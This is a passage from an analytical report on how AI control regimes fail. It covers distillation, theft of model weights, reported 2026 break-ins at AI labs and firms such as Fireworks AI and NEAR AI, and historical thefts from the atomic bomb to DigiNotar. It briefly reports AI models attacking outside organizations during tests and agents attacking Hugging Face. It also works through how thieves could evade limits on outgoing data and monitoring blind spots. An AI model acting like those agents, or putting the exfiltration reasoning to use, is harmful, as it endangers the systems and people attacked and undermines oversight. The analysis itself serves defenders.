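Distillation probably weakens a control regime mainly by reducing the time it gives defenders. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start before others had models with similar abilities. A rival that trains its own model on a hosted model's answers can shorten that head start, and the owner cannot recover the lost months by closing accounts. The owner can still withhold its next model or release it to fewer customers. How much protection this preserves depends on how far ahead the next model is and how quickly defenders use the remaining time.

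Governments can also make distillation less profitable. Eastland reports that Senators Bill Hagerty and Andy Kim planned an amendment to the annual defense bill that would blacklist or sanction Chinese firms that improperly use American models' outputs to train competitors. A sanctioned developer might lose its American customers, and the threat of sanctions might deter further distillation, but a model already trained on Claude's outputs would keep working.

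## When the model's weights are stolen

Thieves who copy a model's weights can run the model without an account, so the owner cannot cut them off by closing one. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

Weights had certainly leaked by then. In March 2023 someone posted LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, on a public message board. Outsiders had also had the chance to steal weights. Researchers from the security company Wiz broke into three services that host AI models and reached customers' private models, according to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024). They told the services, which fixed the flaws.

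No theft of a leading closed model appears to have become public in 2026 either. The nearest case is a pair of breaches at a company that runs models for other firms.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

The California company Fireworks AI runs AI models, many of them open-weight, for more than 10,000 business customers. It discovered the first breach on October 6, 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that intruders used internal Fireworks credentials to enter customer accounts. In a limited number of accounts, they reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models." Secrets are the passwords and keys that programs use to log in to one another. "Incomplete models" could mean half-trained models or fragments of finished ones.

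The second breach began on October 23 at an outside cloud provider. According to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026), the intruders moved from there into Fireworks' development machines the next day and ran their own program. They gained access to billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Inc. Russia's summary of the company's November 9 statement also lists model weights. Greig and Claims Journal do not mention weights in this breach, so the claim that the intruders accessed them is plausible but not well confirmed.

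Even a confirmed theft would probably have left the public almost as well protected as before. If the weights were customized versions of open-weight models, as seems likely, the thieves could have downloaded the originals legally. The customers would have lost trade secrets, but nobody would have gained a dangerous ability that controls were keeping from them.

The stolen keys did more visible damage. Cursor, which makes programming software, had given Fireworks a key to some shared data. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* (2026), an attacker used that key to copy records of programming sessions, then used passwords found in them to enter other Cursor systems. On October 29 the attacker planted a tampered add-on in Cursor's marketplace, where it stayed for about 11 hours and reached at most 5,000 users. Uber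 is notifying almost 150,000 drivers that thieves took their personal data.

Fireworks noticed the October 24 intrusion the same day, according to Inc. Russia, yet Cursor was still finding malicious activity on November 1. Another customer, the software company Notion, first heard of the incident on November 2. Detecting the intrusion quickly at one company did not contain it quickly, because the keys gave access to other companies' systems. Those companies could at least cancel the keys once they knew.

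### RAND's five security levels

Assessments of how well a laboratory protects its weights usually start from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to gain access to the weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting an unknown software flaw. It also defines five security levels, each based on the strength of the attackers a laboratory could probably stop.

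| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of their operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
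| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A company or regulator can use the levels to state a goal. The levels do not show which one any laboratory has reached, and outsiders mostly have to judge that from company statements and leaks.

In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter security for its model Claude Opus 4. It said the new measures should protect the weights against most criminal groups and corporate spies, but did not claim they would stop sophisticated state attackers. This protection corresponds roughly to level 3. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of a related problem, says that most leading developers "might already" be taking the measures required at the lower levels, and that the highest levels could require help from governments.

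In a Reuters investigation published by The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, five people familiar with OpenAI said that staff had raised security concerns since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three of the sources said that OpenAI had not regularly checked its internal tools for security flaws. OpenAI replied that it now does, and that it keeps its weights and much of its most sensitive work outside that repository under strict controls. One source said that in August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, which suggests that its managers also thought the defenses were too weak.

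### Getting in

The weights of a leading model usually sit behind several other systems, so thieves first need a foothold such as an employee's account. Two small companies gained such footholds at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The break-ins became public in September and October, and Reuters discussed both in November.

In July, three researchers at Hacktron, an Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* describes the steps. On July 23 the researchers found a flaw in the outside software that runs OpenAI's discussion forum. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write code to exploit it, but the attempt failed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 that evening, and by the next day the researchers had working attack code from it.

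On the forum's server, the researchers found login tokens, strings of characters that prove a user has already signed in. Some belonged to OpenAI employees and also worked on ChatGPT, so the researchers could use them to read the company's main code store. People familiar with that store told reporters that it holds OpenAI's algorithmic secrets but probably not its weights. The researchers say they stopped when they realized they could read sensitive data, and left a suggested edit to one file as proof. OpenAI canceled the tokens and said it had found only "limited reads." It thanked the researchers for contacting it, so it apparently had not detected them itself.

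Cathedral Systems, an American startup, announced in late October that it had broken into Anthropic. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which got in through third-party business software in less than 12 hours. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Cathedral claims some of the messages discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic says the agents did not reach source code or weights, that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

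Neither break-in tested the defenses around the weights. Hacktron's researchers stopped by choice, and Cathedral submitted its results to Anthropic's bug bounty program. But they do show that a small team can get through a laboratory's outer defenses within days. Three people working for two days is a much smaller operation than the one RAND uses to define level 3. RAND measured attackers by staff, time and money in 2024, and AI has since reduced how much of each an attack requires. A laboratory that was at level 3 in 2024 may have had to improve a great deal to stay there.

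Insiders can skip this stage. In October 2026, federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a conference room. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that executives used the room to brief government officials. The engineer's lawyer denies any foreign involvement, and OpenAI says it has no indication that he took weights, source code or customer data. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device on September 30, about two days after it was installed. Physical searches evidently work sometimes, though prosecutors say that security staff found a second recorder in a bag the engineer left behind on October 5.

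### Reaching the weights

Once inside, thieves have to find a copy of the weights that they can read. A laboratory can make this harder by keeping few copies, limiting access to a few people and requiring two people to approve it each time. It can also encrypt the stored file so that thieves can't use it without the key.

Encryption leaves weights exposed while the model runs, because a chip cannot ordinarily compute with encrypted weights and the software needs them in readable form. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting data only inside a sealed area of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot inspect.

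A breach at NEAR AI in November 2026 shows how this protection can fail. The company sells private AI services and used confidential computing on its servers. An attacker found a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the models inside the sealed area, and could then watch customers' requests as the server processed them. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that confidential computing "does not protect against a vulnerability in the software running inside the environment." An attacker in the same position on a closed model's server could presumably read the weights too. NEAR AI fixed the flaw, replaced the affected credentials, and restored its cloud service after an investigation.

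### Copying the file

A model's weights take time to steal because they are large, and this gives the defender time to respond. A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, if each weight occupies one byte. Sending it out over an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. If the owner limits outgoing data to 1 megabit a second, it takes about 93 days.

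Slow copying helps only if somebody is watching. Suppose, for illustration, that the owner's monitors have a 2 percent chance of noticing the theft on any given day. The chance that they miss it for T days is 0.98^T. Thieves would finish unnoticed about 98 percent of the time if copying took 22 hours, but only about 15 percent of the time if it took 93 days. An owner who stops the 93-day theft on day 60 has lost little, because a model missing a third of its weights will hardly work.

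A machine that sends only text can work within a limit this tight. Serving 200 customers at once, at 50 words a second each and about six bytes a word, takes about half a megabit a second. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing data from the systems that hold its weights, to make the weights harder to steal.

Thieves can work around the limit in several ways. A large service may have thousands of machines, and if thieves could send data from 100 of them at 1 megabit a second each, the copying would again take 22 hours. The owner therefore has to monitor the total data leaving all the machines as well as the amount leaving each one. Thieves could also store each weight with half as many bits, which would cut the time from 93 days to 46 but reduce the model's quality somewhat. An insider could avoid the network by copying the weights to a drive, since a terabyte fits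 on a small one.

The assumption that each day brings a new chance of detection may also be too optimistic. If the monitors have a blind spot, they are no more likely to see the theft on day 90 than on day one. Anthropic had such a blind spot in 2026, although in a different part of its systems. Its models were supposed to have no internet access during some security tests, but an error let them attack outside organizations. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that this happened as early as April and that Anthropic found out only when it audited its tests in July. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told them that Anthropic found these attacks "because they started looking for them." The attacks had gone unnoticed for about as long as a slow theft of weights would take.

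### What still limits a stolen model

The owner cannot recall or disable stolen weights, because they work without anything from the owner. A thief can also copy them faster than anyone can find the copies. The owner and the authorities can still affect how widely people use the stolen model and how much harm it does.

The thief's computing power limits how widely a stolen model can be used. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which fit in one server, have just enough memory for a one-terabyte model, and a thief can rent such a server by the hour. If one server could handle 100 tasks at once, a gang that wanted 10,000 AI agents would need 800 chips, and one that wanted a million would need 80,000. Chip controls and identity checks by cloud companies could stop the largest operations, but they would do little against someone who wants help with a single pathogen or break-in, because that might take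 only one server for a few weeks.

Lawyers can press websites and cloud companies to remove the stolen file. After LLaMA leaked, Meta sent takedown demands to sites that helped people download it, but the file kept circulating. Such demands make a stolen model harder for casual users to find and keep respectable companies from building products on it. They have no effect on thieves who keep the file to themselves.

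Defenders can also repair weaknesses before thieves exploit them. The owner's copy of the model is as good at finding software flaws as the stolen one, and Mozilla's 271 repairs with Mythos Preview show that such work can go quickly. But defenders need access to the model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company could not rely on an American model for its investigation and repairs, so it used an open-weight Chinese model from Z.ai, according to Gallagher and colleagues. An owner who responded to a theft by further restricting access to its model would hold back defenders while the thieves kept using their copy.

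Patches protect only the people who install them. Many victims of the hacking tools leaked from the U.S. National Security Agency in 2017 had not done so. Patching also works much better for computers than for biology, because a software company can send out an update in a day, while developing a vaccine or fitting buildings with air filters takes far longer. A regime that loses a model with dangerous biological skills has fewer ways to contain the damage than one that loses a model with hacking skills.

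### How quickly a stolen model loses its advantage

A stolen model is most dangerous while nobody else can get anything as good. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months. Once open-weight models match the stolen one, a criminal could download one of them instead.

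This makes the limit on outgoing data more valuable than it first appears. If thieves start copying a model on the day of its release and open-weight models catch up four months later, a connection of 100 megabits a second lets the thieves use the stolen model for almost four months before others have an equivalent. At 1 megabit a second, copying takes three months, which leaves them about one. If open-weight models took seven months to catch up, the thieves would have about four months at the slower speed. Thieves who broke in before the release, while the laboratory was still testing the model, would have longer.

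An average lag may also be a poor guide to the most dangerous skills. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Gallagher and colleagues that he expected a Chinese equivalent of Mythos by the end of 2026 or the first quarter of 2027, about nine to twelve months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is one analyst's forecast, but if it is right, a thief who had stolen Mythos Preview in April would have gained a longer lead than the average lag suggests.

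As the advantage fades, W, the harm under a working regime, rises to meet F, the harm during the failure, because the regime no longer keeps that level of ability from anybody. The theft has brought forward a loss of protection that was coming anyway. This is not a recovery in the sense of the earlier formula for the share of protection lost, which would require F to fall back to W.

A stricter regime would change this, because the better it works, the more a successful thief gains. A treaty that stopped open-weight developers from catching up would protect people from everyone except the thieves, who would keep their advantage for years. The same treaty might control chips closely enough to prevent the thieves from running many copies. Still, the four-month lag comes from today's loosely controlled market, so it doesn't show that theft would do little lasting damage under a strict monopoly.

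### States and successor models

These limits are weakest against a state that has its own data centers. It doesn't need to rent chips or find a host for the file. It can keep the theft secret, so that nobody knows to hurry with patches, and it has time to use the model slowly and carefully.

China is the obvious case, and its chip shortage would only partly constrain it. DeepSeek's chief executive considered the 16,000 chips available from Huawei far too few to train a leading model, but by the rough figures above, a hacking campaign with 10,000 agents would need only about 800 H200 chips. Even if Huawei's chips are several times less capable, a government could find enough for such a campaign. It would have more trouble deploying the model across its whole economy.

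A thief could also use the stolen model to help build a better one. Whether this makes the loss permanent depends on how fast the thief can then improve. Suppose the thief is a developer eight months behind the victim, and the theft closes the gap. If a shortage of chips limits the thief to 80 percent of the victim's speed, it loses a fifth of a month every month and is eight months behind again after 40 months. If it can match the victim's speed, it doesn't fall behind again. If AI systems can do much of the research on their successors, and the thief has more chips than the victim, the thief could pull ahead. The victim could then no longer count on having a stronger model for defense.

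The prospect of a thief training a stolen model's successor is serious, but it would take a great deal of computing power. A criminal gang could sell or misuse the stolen model, though it would have no realistic way to train the next one. Among today's possible thieves, only a few states and large companies could come close to doing so. Stolen weights also do not include the data and methods that produced them, although a skilled team could infer some of the methods.

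### Stolen methods

A thief who wants to build new models may find the methods more useful than the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They report that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance, a nearly threefold gain each year. Someone who steals a year of unpublished insights could therefore train models as if they had almost three times as many chips.

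Limits on outgoing data do not prevent the theft of techniques. A written description of a technique might take up 10 kilobytes, which a 1-megabit connection can send in less than a tenth of a second. An employee can also memorize it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal insights and stress that many do not involve hacking. The experts they consulted thought human spying and careless staff were highly feasible routes for attackers at all five levels of ability.

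The known cases fit this view. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the hacker reached only channels open to all staff. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about Google's AI technology for China, according to The Indian Express. Hacktron's researchers got into a store of algorithmic secrets, not weights. Distillation can also copy a model's skills without taking its weights, and in September American security agencies accused six Chinese firms of it, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

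The main defense Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend is compartmentalization, or dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the two highest levels, this could involve isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and conversations. These measures would slow research, and a laboratory in a close race may refuse them. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security." A single national project would have fewer rivals and might accept slower research more readily, but it would also hold more secrets in one place.

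Nobody can take back a stolen insight, and unlike a stolen model, it can improve every later model the thief trains. But it loses value as others discover or publish the same idea, and it does not replace chips. DeepSeek wanted 12.5 times as many chips as Huawei could supply. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, closing that gap through algorithms alone would take about 3.6 halvings, or a stolen lead of about 29 months. No American laboratory is likely to be that far ahead in methods, since DeepSeek has already trained models close to the best of their time.

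## What earlier thefts of closely guarded capabilities led to

No theft of a leading AI model has come to light, so nobody can yet observe the effects of one over several years. Other thefts happened long enough ago for their effects to be visible. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American atomic bomb, and a Pakistani engineer resold stolen technology for enriching uranium. Hackers published attack tools stolen from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), and an intruder forged security certificates at a Dutch company that vouched for websites.

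### Soviet espionage on the atomic bomb

The United States developed the atomic bomb in secret and tested the first one in July 1945. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, had worked since 1944 at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, as part of the British delegation. American codebreakers identified him as a spy in 1949 by deciphering a wartime message from the Soviet mission in New York, as London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* recounts. In January 1950 he signed a statement in London admitting that he had given the Soviet Union information about the weapons' design, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). By then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

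Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union run from one year to three or more. Gordon Dean, who chaired the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates of about two years for Fuchs and other scientists who spied without pay. Babel's *The first nuclear bomb of the USSR was a copy* gives at least three years.

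The lower estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviets fit a 1946 forecast, described in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, that they would need about five years to build a bomb. If spying saved them one or two years, they would otherwise have tested a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. The match may be luck, because other experts were far off. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had directed one of the project's laboratories, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970.

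The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted about four years. If it would otherwise have lasted five or six, the spies shortened it by a fifth to a third. That loss was permanent but far from total. The design went to one government, which had its own reasons not to publish it, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

The United States responded partly by developing a more powerful weapon. Four days after Fuchs confessed, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The Bulletin article leaves open whether the confession influenced that order, but says it definitely influenced his next one. Fuchs had also passed on hydrogen bomb plans, but the researchers Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews concluded that the plans were misleading, according to Time's *The Master Spy Who Failed*. The United States developed the hydrogen bomb more than three years before the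 Soviets did, which restored its lead, but in a more dangerous arms race.

Counterintelligence did not catch every spy in time. The Moscow Times' *Historians unmask fourth Soviet spy in US Manhattan nuclear project* (2019) reports that Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos, passed on information about the bomb between 1944 and 1946. His role stayed hidden for 70 years, until the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes described it.

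### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch firm. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Khan used the designs to build Pakistan's enrichment program and later turned his network of suppliers into an export business.

He made his first major sale in a Dubai hotel room in 1987, when Iranian officials paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs, according to openDemocracy. The designs were evidently not enough. Iran tried to buy parts and build the machines itself but struggled, and in 1993 it agreed to buy complete centrifuges and components.

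Libya placed a much larger order in the mid-1990s. It also received a nuclear weapon design in 2001 or 2002, according to the Arms Control Association. North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000, according to *AQ Khan Redux?* from RUSI, a British defense research institute.

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000, about 13 years after the Dubai sale. The CIA had access to a factory that made centrifuge parts for Libya, according to OODA Loop's press summary. Satellites followed a shipment to Dubai, where the smugglers relabeled it "used machinery" and loaded it onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China. The authorities seized the shipment in October 2003. The Statesman's *How the CIA dismantled AQ Khan’s nuclear network* quotes James Lawler, a former CIA officer, as saying that no more than 10 people at headquarters worked on the operation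 full time.

Libya got its weapon design during the roughly three years between that early penetration and the seizure. Waiting may have helped the CIA trace more of the network, but it also let the network keep selling.

Libya renounced its nuclear weapons program two months after the seizure, and the network collapsed. RUSI finds that no similar network has appeared since. Iran, however, has kept and improved on what it bought. It has developed at least ten centrifuge models and enriched thousands of kilograms of nuclear material. Babel's *Abdul Qadeer Khan created nuclear weapons for Pakistan*, written while Israel was bombing Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, argues that the program would hardly have got so far without Khan. Although bombs can destroy centrifuges, Iranian engineers have known how to build them for decades.

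Khan may have had other customers. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) noted that the full extent of his dealings was unknown, and experts quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Pakistan Network* suspected further buyers but could not prove who they were.

### The NSA's hacking tools

For more than five years the NSA secretly used EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows to break into computers. *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post story in the Daily Herald, reports that some officials discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw because they feared the consequences if the tool got loose. But the tool produced so much intelligence, one former employee comparing its use to "fishing with dynamite," that the agency kept the flaw secret.

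In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. It isn't clear how or when the group obtained them. The agency eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on March 14, 2017. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other Windows tools in a form that even a novice could use.

Microsoft's customers were in a much better position than the publicity suggested. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists twelve of the tools. The company had already fixed the flaws behind nine of them, and the other three did not work on any product it still supported. The March patch dealt with only four of these nine. Microsoft had dealt with the other five in 2014 or earlier, so those tools had lost much of their value before they were published.

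Many organizations had not installed the patch. On May 12, four weeks after the release, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), an official British inquiry into the attack's effects on England's National Health Service (NHS). The U.S. government later blamed North Korea, as VentureBeat's *White House blames Russia for NotPetya cyberattack* notes, though the Daily Herald story calls the attackers criminal hackers.

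A security researcher stopped most of the damage that evening by registering a web address. WannaCry tried to contact this previously unregistered address before locking a machine, and shut itself down if it got a response. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and locked 34 of them out of some of their devices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and the NHS canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

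NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told organizations in March and April to install the patch. It had also inspected 88 trusts before the attack, all of which failed, but it had no power to make them act. All the infected organizations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Each NHS organization looked after its own defense, and this approach failed in many places at once because they all had the same weakness.

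The government estimated that the WannaCry attack cost the NHS £92 million. About £72 million of that went on computer specialists after the attack, and £19 million was lost care, according to Public Finance's *WannaCry NHS cyber attack ‘cost £92m’* (2018). The figure is rough. Imperial College London's *NHS cyber-attacks could delay life-saving care and cost millions* says the estimate assumes the attack disrupted 1 percent of all services, although nobody had collected data from family doctors at the time.

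NotPetya followed on June 27 and cost much more. Russian military hackers planted it in an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file taxes, and it spread to the networks of multinational companies. It looked like ransomware, but the attackers had no way to unlock the files. The security firm ESET estimated that 80 percent of the damage was in Ukraine, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018).

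Eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug company Merck and $400 million at FedEx, according to *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020). The paper conservatively estimates that these companies' customers lost a further $7.3 billion, with the losses concentrated among those that had few alternative suppliers.

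The patch gave less protection against NotPetya, which could enter one unpatched computer, collect passwords from its memory with a second tool called Mimikatz, and use them to log in to patched machines on the same network. Mimikatz was already circulating among hackers, so the NSA's leak was only one cause of the damage. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million. It had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days, while staff handled most of its business by hand. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its computer systems were not fully integrated.

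### DigiNotar's forged certificates

DigiNotar was a small Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. It issued certificates, digitally signed files that a browser checks before treating a connection as secure. Browser makers decide which authorities' certificates their browsers accept. In 2011 any accepted authority could issue a certificate for almost any site, so an intruder at DigiNotar could impersonate Google.

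Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch government in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on June 17, 2011, reached the part that held the signing servers on July 1, and issued the first forged certificate on July 10. DigiNotar noticed on July 19, after its staff repaired a routine test that compared the certificates it had issued with its records. It canceled the forgeries it could find, hired a security firm, and by the end of July believed the matter was over. In *Operation Black Tulip*, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, criticizes DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the government.

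DigiNotar had missed a forged certificate that worked for all of Google's main sites. From August 4 someone used it to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost entirely in Iran. The attacker could probably read the victims' email and steal their passwords. On August 28 an Iranian Gmail user posted a question about a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites and had blocked his connection. DigiNotar canceled the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder had issued it.

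Investigators eventually identified 531 forged certificates, but they could not be sure they had found them all, because the intruder had controlled all eight signing servers and tampered with the logs stored on them. Canceling only the known forgeries was therefore not enough. On September 3 the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so stopped accepting any of the company's certificates, which they could do without its cooperation. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20.

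Cutting off DigiNotar also hurt those who relied on its genuine certificates, including the Dutch government, whose online services it disrupted, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. DigiNotar's government certificates were not all canceled until September 28. The Dutch tax administration kept using some other DigiNotar certificates after November 1, with extra security, and accepted the remaining risk.

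The longer-term repair was Certificate Transparency, a monitoring system that Google engineers published in 2013. Certificate authorities enter new certificates in public logs that anyone can search and nobody can secretly alter. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new public certificates without proof of logging. The logs let website owners find certificates they never requested, though they don't prevent forgery. Under this system, the intruder would have had to record the forged Google certificate in a public log or have Chrome reject it.

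### Protection returned in some cases, but the secrets did not

| Case | What the thieves took | Time to detection | What defenders contained | What was permanent | Who did the containing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1944–1949 | Weapon designs | About five years for Fuchs, decades for Seborer | Further spying by Fuchs | Soviet knowledge and the end of the American monopoly | American codebreakers and British authorities |
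| Khan network, 1970s–2003 | Centrifuge designs, which Khan later resold with equipment | About 13 years from the first major sale | The network and Libya's program | Iranian and North Korean knowledge | Mainly American intelligence, with Libya's later cooperation |
| NSA tools, 2016–2017 | Ready-made attack tools | Unknown, because the date of the theft is unknown | Attacks through the flaws, on patched machines | Public copies of the tools and the harm from the attacks | Microsoft, a researcher and the owners of computers |
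| DigiNotar, 2011 | Use of the power to sign certificates | 32 days from entry, nine from the first forgery | Use of the forged certificates in updated browsers | Exposure of private messages, and the company's collapse | Browser makers and the Dutch government, after a user's warning |

No custodian could erase what the thieves had learned or recover every copy of what they had taken. Libya comes closest to an exception, since it handed over its centrifuges and its copy of the weapon design. But other copies may have survived, and Libya's decision did not change what Iran knew.

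How much protection was restored varied widely. Browser makers restored most of it within weeks of discovering the forged Google certificate. Microsoft's patch protected people who installed it against direct attack through EternalBlue. Breaking up the Khan network stopped future sales and ended one customer's program, but two other customers' programs continued. Nothing restored the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. The claim that protection is often partly restored therefore fits three of these cases, though the Khan case only loosely.

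Defenders did best where they could change the thing under attack. Microsoft could patch Windows, and browser makers could stop accepting a company's certificates. But nobody could change the physics of a nuclear explosion to make Fuchs's information useless.

The two software cases also left some people safer than before the theft. EternalBlue had worked against Windows users for years without their knowledge, and the patch stopped both the NSA and criminals from using it. Certificate Transparency made forged certificates easier to find at every authority, not only at DigiNotar. By the earlier formula, the expected harm from these particular attacks fell below its level before the failure, though this did not compensate the people harmed in the meantime.

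Four well-documented thefts cannot show how often recovery happens, especially since successful thieves try to leave no record.

### Outsiders made many of the repairs

In the software cases, much of the repair came from outside the organization that had failed. The NSA could not patch Windows, and it was a researcher who stopped WannaCry. DigiNotar could not make browsers reject its certificates, and it had missed the attack that a Gmail user's post exposed. Khan took his designs from a Dutch firm, but American intelligence broke up his network. In doing so it was protecting a wider system of nuclear controls in which the United States was a leading member. In the atomic case, however, the codebreakers worked for the same government that had lost the secret.

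The custodians' own actions still mattered a great deal. Because the NSA warned Microsoft, customers could install a patch before the tools became public. Without that warning, there might have been no patch when WannaCry spread, and users would have had to rely on firewalls or disconnect their machines. DigiNotar, by contrast, kept quiet for almost six weeks after finding the intrusion, and the attack on Google users took place during that time. Outsiders can repair only the failures they know about, so a secretive regime may keep them from helping.

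The outsiders were generally companies with central control over widely used products, rather than the small, independent defenders that advocates of distributed defense have in mind. Only Microsoft could issue an official patch for Windows, and a few browser makers could remove a certificate authority for almost everyone on the web. Their central control allowed them to act quickly. The researcher and the Gmail user better fit the idea of distributed defense, and their contributions were important, but the user needed DigiNotar and the browser makers to act on his warning.

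DigiNotar also shows that adding custodians can weaken a system. Each certificate authority could vouch for almost any site, so an attacker needed to break into only one. Adding more authorities would have given attackers more targets unless each authority could vouch only for certain sites. The public logs helped because they let outsiders check the authorities without giving those outsiders the power to issue certificates.

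### Differences between these cases and AI

The atomic cases are poor guides to how fast a stolen AI model would spread. A country with a bomb design still needs large plants to produce enriched uranium or plutonium. Dean said in 1950 that the Soviet Union was rapidly exhausting its uranium deposits in Czechoslovakia and Germany. Iran struggled for years to build centrifuges even with Khan's drawings. The need for equipment also allowed the CIA to track a ship carrying it.

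Software can spread without a supply chain like the one for uranium and centrifuges. The WannaCry attack began 28 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and the NotPetya attack began 74 days after. Model weights can spread just as easily once someone publishes them, although a thief needs chips to run many copies. Tracking nuclear materials and equipment worked as a defense over decades, but the same approach would have little chance of finding every copy of a file.

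EternalBlue is a better comparison for speed but a worse one for repair, because it exploited a single flaw and any machine could be protected by installing one patch. A capable AI model can look for another flaw after defenders fix the first. Defenders can use their own models to find flaws too, but they would have to keep finding and fixing them instead of issuing a single fix.

The NSA case may also be misleading because the Shadow Brokers announced what they had, which frightened officials into warning Microsoft. If a foreign intelligence service had taken the same tools and used them sparingly, as a state might use a stolen AI model, the NSA might not have known that it needed to warn the company.

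Of these cases, DigiNotar most resembles a breach of hosted access, because the intruder used the company's signing keys on the company's own equipment. Outsiders could make the resulting certificates worthless by changing which ones browsers accepted, but they have no comparable way to make stolen model weights useless.

The DigiNotar case is more useful for judging Buterin's proposed pause button. If someone stole the button's signing keys, the system could recover only if the chips accepted new ones. DigiNotar's legitimate customers suffered when browsers rejected its certificates, and replacing the keys could likewise disrupt hospitals or power companies that depended on the same chips.

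## Capture and abuse of central powers that were later reversed

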